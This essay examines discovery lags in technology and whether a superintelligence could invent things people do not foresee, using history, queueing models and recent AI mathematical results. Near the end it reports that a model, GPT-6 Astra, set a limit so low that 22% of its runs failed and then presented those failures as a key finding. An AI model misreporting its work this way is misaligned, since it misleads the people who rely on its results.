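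Technologies can be hard in different ways. The yttrium cuprate superconductor was hard to find but easy to make. It takes a few powdered chemicals, oxygen and a furnace at a little over 900 °C. Pupils at a Californian high school made some within months of the discovery. Fission was similar, since Fermi's simple neutron source was enough to split a few uranium atoms. Nobody had tried and failed to make either. The selection effect applies to things people have attempted, so we can infer little from it about things they have never thought of attempting.

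A discovery can also make a different technology easier to build. The magnets in the SPARC tokamak use a close relative of the yttrium cuprate. For a given design, the fusion power from each cubic metre of fuel rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives about 16 times the power and allows a much smaller machine. No fusion engineer in 1985 could have planned on that material. It was hard to turn into a magnet, because the ceramic is brittle and carries large currents only if its crystals line up. Manufacturers had to learn to deposit it in thin layers on miles of metal tape, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems did not test its first full-size magnet until 2021, 34 years after the schoolroom experiments.

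## The time between possibility and discovery

In 1987, pupils in California made a superconductor that chemists could probably have made by about 1900 if they had known the recipe. Chemists already knew its ingredients and had furnaces hot enough to bake them. Liquid air, which companies began to produce in quantity in the 1890s, would have cooled the material enough for it to superconduct.

Its discovery lag was therefore about 87 years, compared with perhaps 25 for fission. If similar lags are under way now, then some technologies are held back only by missing knowledge, and the second premise is right. The evidence has to come from lags that have ended, and their causes matter as much as their length, since people may have been waiting for better metal or for customers rather than for an idea.

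### Dating the start of a lag

It is much harder to date when an invention became possible than when it was made, because a device that looks simple may depend on a part that nobody thinks to mention. Jason Crawford discusses several examples in *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, an essay on The Roots of Progress. The steam-spun ball that Hero of Alexandria described in the first century produced very little turning force, so it doesn't show that the Romans could have had steam power, as people sometimes conclude. James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times as much turning force, by one analysis that Crawford cites. According to one explanation in *Why did it take so long*, Crawford's collection of such cases, even the wheel may have depended on metal tools, which carpenters needed to make an axle that turned without too much friction.

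The electronic computer has a firmer starting date. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed ENIAC in 1945. Its vacuum tubes let it multiply more than 2,000 times as fast as the Harvard Mark I, which used magnetic relays. Other groups had already built computers from slower parts, and the armed forces badly wanted faster ones, so Crawford is confident that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum-tube amplifier appeared in 1907. That would make the lag at most 38 years. It may have been much shorter, since ENIAC needed over 17,000 tubes and early ones may have failed too often.

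How long an invention takes to appear also depends on whether anyone would buy it. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, Crawford measures the delay only from when an invention is both technically possible and cheap enough for someone to buy. Reachability depends only on tools, materials and industry. A lag measured from the date an invention became reachable can therefore include years when people could have built it but had no use for it, and better knowledge would not have shortened those years.

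### Inventions that came late

In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010), the economist Alex Tabarrok used the title phrase for inventions that people could have made much earlier. One of his examples is the randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. Tabarrok could imagine Aristotle or a student of his recommending it. The ancient Greeks had dice and could have detected a large effect by counting who recovered, but doctors did not adopt the method until the 1940s.

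The bicycle is a more popular but less convincing example. Its first two-wheeled ancestor dates from 1817, though it looks like something a medieval clockmaker could have built. Crawford (2019) tested the usual explanations in *Why did we wait so long for the bicycle?* and rejected two of them. Bad roads were not the main obstacle, because people took up cycling before the roads improved and then campaigned for better ones. Horses were not the main obstacle either, because a bicycle cost less to buy and keep, and inventors had been trying to do without horses for centuries. From the early 1400s, those inventors copied the carriage, designing four-wheeled vehicles that were probably too large and heavy to be practical. Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, instead put two wheels in line under a single rider, who pushed against the ground with both feet. According to IEEE Spectrum, Drais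 covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage.

Drais's machine may have depended on a new technology as well as a new idea. Crawford described it as made of wood and iron, but the computer scientist Nick Szabo pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been essential. Later bicycles depended more clearly on manufacturing. Early pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a rider could go faster only with a bigger wheel. This led to the penny-farthing, which tended to tip its rider over the front. The safer chain-driven bicycle of 1885 needed small, accurate and affordable chains and gears. In 2019 Crawford thought the deepest causes of the delay were economic and cultural, but he later wrote that materials, manufacturing and the size of the market explained it fairly well. Pedals are the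 one part for which only the idea seems to have been missing. Craftsmen had used cranks for centuries, yet it took more than 20 years, and perhaps more than 40, for someone to add pedals to Drais's design. But the fashion for his machine had died out by 1820, so few people had a reason to improve it.

The flying shuttle is a better case. For some 5,000 years, weavers made cloth by passing a shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, back and forth by hand between the lengthwise threads. In 1733 John Kay added a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch the shuttle, and a string to jerk it across. The historian Anton Howes argues in *Is Innovation in Human Nature?* that this took no new material, science or special skill. Kay had no unusual incentive either. Competitors copied his patented design, and angry weavers drove him out of the country.

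Wide cloth needed two people at the loom to pass the shuttle between them, and Kay's device let one person do the work. Spinning was slow, so faster weavers would have run short of yarn, but the device saved a wage even without any extra yarn. Knowledge therefore seems to have been all that was missing. Howes thinks most people simply never consider improving things. At a conference Howes attended, hundreds of people wore name tags that kept flipping over, and only one had written their name on the back.

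Naval signalling shows how easily such a conclusion can go wrong. Navies had ships, flags and an urgent need to communicate for thousands of years, but no flag-based messaging system until the late 1700s. This puzzled Crawford until Howes explained that sailors needed telescopes to make out the flags at a distance. Telescopes date from 1608, so the discovery lag was at most a century or two.

The long delay before general anaesthesia is harder to explain. Valerius Cordus described how to make ether in 1540, and the physician Paracelsus noticed in the same period that chickens fed a substance like it fell asleep and woke unharmed. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy wrote that nitrous oxide seemed able to destroy pain and might be useful in surgery. For the next four decades people inhaled both substances for fun while surgeons operated on patients who were awake. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia,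 finally used ether in an operation in 1842. After William Morton demonstrated it publicly in Boston in 1846, surgeons in London were using it within about two months, so a lack of demand doesn't explain the delay. Davy's suggestion was in print, like Ida Noddack's remark about uranium, but nobody did the easy experiment needed to test it.

A few cases cannot show how common long lags are. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a more systematic attempt by the writer Brian Potter, who used the AI model Claude to assess whether many inventions could have been made earlier. Most could not. The aeroplane, for example, needed a light and powerful engine, so it was not feasible until the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The inventions furthest behind their time were the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. Potter's method probably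 exaggerates the lags, because anyone who overlooks a necessary part, as Crawford did with the bearings, will think an invention was possible earlier than it was.

Crawford now regards most delays as normal, because invention takes people with time, money and the inclination to try, and such people were once scarce. Crawford expects waits of many years for recent inventions, several decades for those of the 18th and 19th centuries, and centuries for earlier ones. One reader objected that social restrictions could explain any delay, which makes the model hard to disprove. Even if Crawford is right, though, the model supports the premise, because a shortage of inventors delays an invention by delaying the discovery of the knowledge it needs.

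### From published science to industry

Economists have measured a related delay between the publication of scientific work and its effect on industry. In 1990, James Adams compared the growth of scientific literature with productivity in American manufacturing and found that the effect took roughly 20 years to appear. Edwin Mansfield asked 76 large American firms about new products and processes that would have come much later, or not at all, without recent academic research. The average time from the research to the product was about seven years in his 1991 paper and about six in a 1998 follow-up.

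The two economists' figures differ partly because they counted different things. Mansfield defined "recent" research as work from the previous 15 years, which excluded the longest delays. Adams included the time an industry took to absorb new science and become more productive, which is longer than the time to a first product. Crawford's rule of thumb falls in the same range. He is not surprised by a gap of a decade after a key enabling technology, or of two or three decades after a scientific discovery.

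These figures include time spent on experiments and factories, which better ideas alone would not have removed, so none of them measures only the lag in discovery. They also leave out every published result that industry could use but has not yet noticed, and those cases matter most to the premise.

### Simultaneous discovery

Two people often make the same invention at almost the same time, which would be surprising if inventions often stayed within reach for decades before anyone noticed. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone filing reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray's on 14 February 1876. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such coincidences, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected more than 260. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries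 in Science*, Merton wrote that they suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people turn their attention to the problem. On this view, most inventions are made soon after they come within reach, so at any time few that are within reach remain unmade.

For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Potter took about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each. He reports that 105 of them (55%) had more than one independent inventor, counting even people who only described a workable design. In 72 cases (38%), at least two people succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries, for example, discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

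The rate is far lower for ordinary research. Matt Clancy reviewed the evidence in New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* and estimated the rate at about 2% to 3% of scientific papers. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where a central database records nearly every protein structure, two or more teams had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. American patent disputes between rival inventors imply a rate of about 0.02%.

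Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would go undiscovered if its discoverer had given up. If the chance that someone else finds it is a constant *p* each year, the average wait is 1/*p* years, and the chance that it is still undiscovered after 20 years is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. At 2.5% a year, the average wait is 40 years, and 60% of ideas are still undiscovered after 20. For an important idea, Clancy supposes a chance of 10% a year, which cuts the average wait to 10 years and the share still undiscovered after 20 years to 12%. The 40-year estimate is probably too short for undiscovered ideas, because it comes from topics that at least one person had already chosen to study.

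The evidence from coincidences is strongest for inventions whose value people could see in advance. Clancy expects the longest waits for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter doubts that this leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because his list includes some inventions of that kind and still has a high rate of coincidences. But the list contains only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it omits anything that everyone has missed.

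Nearly simultaneous discoveries do not prove that a lag was short, either. Horace Wells, a Connecticut dentist, began using nitrous oxide as an anaesthetic in 1844, two years after Long's first operation with ether and without knowing of it. Ether had been available for three centuries. A change in what people pay attention to can produce simultaneous discoveries, just as a new tool can.

The Cold War let us see almost directly what a large group of able people had missed. American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades, with much the same tools. When contact resumed around 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Diaconis had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, while Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy adds that Soviet results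 did not obviously transform American mathematics, perhaps because the most important ones had already reached America or because Americans had found them independently.

### Apples that nobody picks

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a way to estimate how many discoveries people miss in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Imagine a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up and grab one at random. Several hands may close on the same apple, while other apples are left untouched. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of independent events scattered at random. If the average number of finders per discovery is μ, the share of discoveries with exactly *n* finders is

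*P*(*n*) = *e*<sup>−μ</sup> μ<sup>*n*</sup> / *n*!

With one man per apple, μ is 1, and the share with no finder is *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%. Price compared the rest of the distribution with Merton's cases:

| Number of finders | Price's model, per 1,000 discoveries | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
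| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

The match is close for two, three and four finders. In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted the same kind of distribution to three lists of discoveries without assuming that μ was 1. The best-fitting values of μ were about 1.2 for Ogburn and Thomas's list, 1.4 for Merton's and 0.8 for a longer list of Simonton's own, which imply that people missed 30%, 25% and 45% of the possible discoveries, respectively.

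These percentages are much less secure than they look, because a handful of unusual cases can nearly halve the estimate. In a Poisson distribution, the number of discoveries with three finders divided by the number with two equals μ/3. Merton's counts of 51 and 179 give a μ of about 0.85 and a missed share of 43%. Simonton's fit to the same list gave 25% because it also included the few discoveries with many finders.

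The larger problem is that nobody has observed the first row of the table, which counts the discoveries nobody made. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post that applies a Poisson model to mathematicians who prove the same theorem, notes that its sample leaves out unproved theorems. Every list of discoveries has the same gap. In 1986, Simonton simulated six versions of the discovery process, including some in which researchers heard about one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same pattern of double and triple discoveries, but they produced different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. A good fit to the lower rows is therefore very little evidence that a model is right about the first.

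The Poisson distribution has also failed to fit larger samples. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four sets of discoveries: Merton's cases, 1,434 collected by Simonton, 880 from the protein database and 624 that they identified from citations. All four sets had more discoveries with many finders than a Poisson distribution predicts. Li, Lin and Wu still agree with Merton about inevitability, because other people were often close behind the person who got the credit. However, their citation method could overcount shared discoveries, because it treats papers as versions of one discovery if they displaced the same earlier paper, which two different advances could also do.

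An excess of discoveries with many finders suggests that some discoveries are much easier to make than others, which would raise the share that people miss. Suppose half of all discoveries attract 1.8 finders on average and the other half 0.2. The overall average is still 1, but people miss 49% of discoveries instead of 37%, and most of these are from the harder half.

Price's model also has no dates. If another 1,000 men reached for the same tree, the untouched share of the fruit would fall from 37% to 14%, but the model doesn't specify when that would happen. People may make a missed discovery next year or not for centuries.

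### How many could be waiting now

Little's law, a result about queues that John Little proved in 1961, brings time back in. In a steady queue, the average number waiting equals the average number of arrivals per year multiplied by the average wait in years:

*L* = λ*W*

The law holds no matter how irregular the individual waits are. Here, a technology joins the queue when it becomes reachable and leaves when someone discovers it. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

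Suppose two major technologies become reachable each year and wait an average of 30 years to be discovered. Then 2 × 30 = 60 are waiting now. If a superintelligence cut the average wait to 3 years, the queue would settle at 2 × 3 = 6. If the queue shrank to that size over three years, people would see 60 discoveries in that time, 54 from the shrinking queue plus the usual six. Discoveries would then return to two a year, because nobody can build a technology before it is reachable. The rate would stay higher only if the system also made more technologies reachable each year, for instance by inventing better tools.

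The calculation assumes a *steady state*, in which the arrival rate and the average wait have stayed about the same for long enough that the queue neither grows nor shrinks. History has not been that steady. If the arrival rate had been rising by 3% a year and had only now reached two a year, and every technology waited exactly 30 years, about 40 would be waiting instead of 60. The queue would also be shorter if waits have been shrinking, as Crawford believes, because the average wait for past inventions would then be too long for present ones.

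Little's law also shows how prompt invention and a long queue can coexist. Suppose 90% of technologies wait only 5 years and the other 10% wait 255 years, so that the average is still 30 years. If two technologies become reachable each year, the prompt ones contribute 1.8 × 5 = 9 to the queue and the neglected ones contribute 0.2 × 255 = 51. A historian looking back at finished inventions would find, as Potter did, that nearly all had come quickly, even though most of the technologies waiting at any moment would be neglected ones. The figure of 51 is surely too high for the real world, since it assumes that major technologies were already becoming reachable at two a year in the 1770s.

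## Whether a more capable system could invent what people do not foresee

If unbuilt technologies are already within reach, a more capable system would probably develop some of them before people did. They would not necessarily be surprising, since people might have had the same ideas without pursuing them.

An invention can surprise people because they did not think its goal was possible, because they did not expect the device that achieves it, or because they do not know why the device works. X-rays surprised doctors because hardly anyone had hoped to see a living person's bones without cutting. The bicycle served an old goal, travel without a horse, with an unexpected machine that anyone who saw it could understand. General anaesthetics did what surgeons had always wanted, but researchers still argue about exactly how they work. Sanders's forecast of familiar inventions is mainly about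 goals, while Yudkowsky's arguments are mainly about devices and why they work.

### An air conditioner in the 11th century

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or predict precisely what it can do. This usually happens because the agent is smarter than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well by making the predicted moves. But an agent that is less competent than people overall can still be uncontainable if it searches options that people find hard to explore.

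How much a more capable system could invent that people do not foresee depends on the domain. Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to a particular intelligence, if it has too many irregular options for that intelligence to search for the best ones, and if its known rules do not set firm limits on what could happen. Noughts and crosses is not rich for an adult. Chess is richer, and a real game of chess is richer still, because a player can also distract the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece when nobody is looking. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all real problems are rich. He proposed, as a working figure based on judgement rather than calculation, at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence would be uncontainable if it could do more than report which mathematical statements have proofs.

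*Strong* uncontainability adds the condition that the agent knows facts people lack, so they would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it. The gas sheds this heat outdoors and turns to liquid, which then evaporates indoors at low pressure and becomes cold. Someone who did not know how pressure affects temperature would not see how a pump and some pipes, part of which get hot, could cool a house.

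They would soon believe in the machine if they sat in the room it cooled. Strong uncontainability is about what people can recognise beforehand, and they may learn the explanation later. It is also limited in domains that people know well. For example, even a very clever chemist cannot turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

If Carroll is right that physicists know the laws of everyday matter, an unknown law is unlikely to play the part that pressure and temperature play in this story. An unknown consequence of known laws still could, as one did with the cuprate superconductors.

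### Photographs and chess

Scott Alexander's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2025) uses a chimpanzee to illustrate the same dispute. A chimpanzee that has climbed a tree might feel safe from humans, because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The essay's sceptic replies that humans have better imaginations than chimpanzees, and that a working starship would not seem like magic to us because we already tell stories about starships, even though we can't build them.

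This reply applies better to goals than to devices. The chimpanzee presumably understands the goal well enough, since other animals climb trees, but it cannot imagine the helicopter. Humans who write about starships are in a similar position if they have no idea what sort of engine would work.

Alexander thought he had felt the same surprise as the chimpanzee when he watched o3, an OpenAI model, play GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photo was taken. He gave it a Street View image and several of his own unpublished photos, after removing the metadata and flipping them left to right.

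| Photograph | True location | o3's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| A featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, but 110 miles off when asked for a point |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | A few miles north of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, within 8 km |
| A student's room | Northern California | Ohio |
| A close-up of a lawn | Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
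| A close-up of a brown river | The Mekong, Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong as fourth choice |
| A house | Michigan | Minnesota |

In a separate contest, o3 only narrowly beat an expert player, Sam Patterson, and a few other people scored higher than o3 on the same pictures. Alexander thought those pictures were too easy to be a good test, but his readers' trials, which he collected in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, also had mixed results. One reader tried five photographs, and o3 placed one exactly and another on the wrong continent.

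Alexander ended up slightly calmer because o3 seemed to use clues that people can follow, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the sky. The results are weak evidence about invention, since every photograph has a location to find. But they suggest that people underestimate how much they could infer from evidence they already have, as Fermi's group did in 1934.

Sanders drew the opposite conclusion from AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind trained in 2017 without any human games. It learned chess in under a day and lost only 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. Yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could follow most of its moves. Human champions did not become dramatically better afterwards. According to Sanders, the main lessons were perhaps to advance the h-file pawn a little more often and to be less afraid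 of sacrificing pawns. He expects that a superintelligence designing a paperclip factory would give similarly familiar advice about equipment, metals and shipping.

Chess is a favourable example for Sanders because its rules fix the goal and every legal move, but it has still produced surprises. From 1851 chess players generally believed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops by reaching a certain position. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs used a computer to work backwards from the possible endings and showed that the bishops nearly always win, though they can need 66 moves. Sanders estimated that a grandmaster should easily beat AlphaZero if it started without its queen. Programmers have since trained versions of another program, Leela, to play without a queen, and these have beaten some grandmasters in fast games.

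Go changed more than chess did. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals began to invade corners early, which teachers had long discouraged. One of Sanders's readers suggested ordering noughts and crosses, chess and Go by richness and extrapolating, which gives a less reassuring answer than chess alone.

### A reactor design in 1900 and in 1935

Suppose someone had shown a physicist in 1900 the plans for Fermi's reactor in Chicago. The plans show a very large stack of graphite blocks, with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide at regular intervals. Wooden strips covered with cadmium slide in and out. The physicist would have known every material, and might have known that uranium was radioactive.

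Yudkowsky's description fits this physicist well, because nothing in the plans would have looked like a source of power. The stack has no fire or engine. The graphite slows neutrons and the cadmium absorbs them, but nobody yet knew that neutrons existed. The size would have seemed especially odd, because a stack of this design sustains a reaction only if it is large enough. Even the goal was unfamiliar, since nobody had yet estimated how much energy atoms held.

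It fits a physicist of 1935 much less well. By then Fermi's group had found that slow neutrons are often better at causing reactions, and physicists knew that cadmium absorbs them. Szilard was already looking for an element that would sustain a chain reaction. He would probably have seen at once what the stack was for and concluded from the plans that uranium must give off neutrons, which was the fact he was missing.

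Between 1900 and 1935 physicists learned about the nucleus and the neutron, but they did not become cleverer. How baffling a future invention looks will therefore depend partly on how much of the relevant science people already know. For machines made of ordinary matter, people today are probably closer to Szilard's position than to the 1900 physicist's. They could often figure out why a strange design works, even if they would never have thought of it.

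### Devices that machines have designed

Computers without general intelligence have been producing strange designs for decades. In 1996 Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to designs and keeps the best performers, to develop a circuit that could tell a slow electrical tone from a faster one. He tested each candidate on a real chip. The final circuit worked without a clock to keep time, and it relied on several parts of the chip that had no wired connection to its output. It worked less well when Thompson moved it to another area of the same chip, so it was evidently using physical quirks that engineers normally try to avoid.

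Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, reported a stranger case in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Some of their circuits produced the right output by acting as radio receivers. They picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial, so they would have failed in a room without computers. Nobody had listed radio waves as an available input, but the physics was ordinary, and Bird and Layzell worked out what had happened.

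In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) set a much harder problem, designing a gravitational wave detector. Gravitational waves slightly stretch and squeeze space. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, splits a laser beam between two arms 4 kilometres long and compares the returning light. There are more than 100 million ways to arrange ten mirrors and beam splitters in such a detector, not counting the choice of distances and laser powers.

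Krenn and colleagues made this search easier by starting with a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. A mirror can reflect nearly all the light or almost none of it, so changing the grid's adjustable numbers can turn it into very different instruments, including one with LIGO's layout. The smallest grid had up to 187 of these numbers. A program ran about 1,000 searches at once, improved the most promising designs, and removed parts that did nothing. Another program calculated how sensitive each detector would be, within realistic limits on laser power and mirror quality.

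The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and produced 50 designs that outperform LIGO Voyager, a planned successor to today's detectors. Krenn and colleagues first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each task, so better tuning alone does not explain the designs' advantage. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. Such a detector could observe a given event 4.1 times as far away, and so cover a volume of space about 69 times as large.

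The physicists then worked out how several designs functioned. Most of these fed laser light into each arm from the side instead of splitting one beam at the corner. The best general-purpose design used two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. Its layout looked unusual, but it responded to a gravitational wave in the same basic way as LIGO. The results are simulated, and nobody has built any of the detectors. But the simulation uses well-tested optics, so it is much more reliable than a model of a nanofactory.

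Engineers have built other machine-designed devices. A bent-wire antenna that NASA researchers evolved by computer flew on three small satellites in 2006. In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University described a way to design the metal structures that guide radio waves on wireless chips. Engineers usually start with a known shape and adjust it. The Princeton method instead divides the area into small squares, and a program chooses which ones contain metal. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares allows 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, patterns. The group trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would behave much faster than a full simulation could, so the program could find a design within minutes. The patterns look almost random. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them, but some work better than conventional designs, while others contain faults that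 a person has to correct.

In this case nobody has a short explanation, but the physics is known. An engineer can confirm that any one pattern works by solving the equations for radio waves in it, but no known rule would have led the engineer to draw that pattern.

General-purpose AI models now design physical things too. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* that OpenAI found 35 of 322 proteins designed with its GPT-6.2 model attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular molecule, so both the goal and the mechanism were familiar.

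In all these cases, people chose the goal and gave the machine a way to score its attempts. The projects are good evidence that machines can find devices people would not have designed, but poor evidence about goals nobody has imagined, because a person who writes the scoring rule has already imagined the goal.

### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In mathematics, AI has achieved things that experts had thought impossible. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a square grid with unit spacing give about 2*n* pairs. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that steps in many directions all had length one. The number of pairs then grows slightly faster than *n*, but more slowly than *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> for any fixed positive δ. He conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, and OpenAI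 says this remained the prevailing belief.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points, *n*, with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that the exponent can be 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). The best known upper limit on the exponent is still 4/3, from 1984. At Sawin's exponent, the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>-fold, so the result matters because it refutes the conjecture rather than for any practical arrangement of points.

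The new construction keeps the scale fixed and moves to richer and richer number systems, which contain more and more differences of length one. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace its crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier mathematicians. The Decoder reports that Thomas Bloom's surprise was "dampened slightly" when he learned that the result was a disproof, and again when he saw the construction.

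Live in the Future summarises Bloom's four reasons why no human had found it. A mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, think of moving the original construction into general number systems, and know enough of an advanced branch of number theory to finish. People can do each of these things, but if one geometer in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. A model that can draw on many fields and work without getting bored has an advantage here, even if it never produces an idea that a person couldn't have had.

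OpenAI's solution may not have been a lucky accident. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents that worked on the same problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. After 15 rounds, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn several numbers into several others by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point. If it is a constant other than zero, two different inputs very close together never give the same output. The conjecture was that no two inputs anywhere would then give the same output, and that another polynomial map could always undo the first.

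Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts its history. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Well-known mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable 5 model to find a map in three dimensions that refutes it. Its three outputs are:

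(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A mathematician in 1939 could have checked the counterexample by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* on the day Alpöge announced it. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

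The map was far harder to find than to check. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) points out that the determinant for a map of this degree could have contained some 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which had to cancel. A map of that degree with three variables and three outputs has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each output, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

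Tao also gives an explanation that mathematicians found afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so within a small region it stays clear which root came from the linear polynomial. Once the overall scale is fixed, multiplication is therefore a map that is invertible locally but not globally.

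The remaining step was to find a slice of this larger space that polynomials can convert into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify by calculation that such a slice exists but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Most of the reason the example works was therefore understood within days of its discovery, after 87 years in which nobody had found it.

### How far cheap checks carry over to devices

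Alpöge's map came with everything needed to judge it, which is unusual even in mathematics. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that a computer-checkable version of the unit distance proof took 14,831 lines of code and still assumed two earlier results. But a patient mathematician can check a proof completely without measuring anything. By contrast, Fermi could not have worked out in January 1939, by calculation alone, how many neutrons fission releases.

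The nearest physical equivalents are things that are cheap to make and test. If a test costs *c* and a share *p* of the proposals work, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. At OpenAI's rate of 35 in 322, that is about nine tests for each protein that works, which is affordable for small laboratory samples but would be ruinous for fusion power stations. Testing cuprate superconductors was more like testing proteins, because a laboratory could bake a new mixture and measure its resistance within days. Fission was also cheap to discover, but Fermi's reactor was expensive to test.

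A simulation can replace some of these tests, but then the designs are only as reliable as the simulation. Searches tend to exploit any difference between a high score and a working device, as happened with the radio circuits in Sussex. Krenn and colleagues had to calculate each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies, because with fewer the search often produced pathological designs. A system that understood what its users wanted might avoid such designs, but it could still be wrong about physics that the simulation left out. The mathematical results are therefore a good guide to what AI might do with molecules, materials and small circuits, but a poor guide to what it might do with large machines that have many untested parts.

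### Models that reuse old ideas

Research rarely comes with a check as exact as Alpöge's, and current models do much worse without one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit set so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

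In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly. They asked two models to invent a new way of training AI that would match a method from a recent paper neither model had seen, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time on specialised AI chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better, achieving 15% of the human method's improvement after allowing for speed, but its method seemed to copy earlier ones. Anthropic's Fable 5, which had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture that summer, achieved no real improvement.

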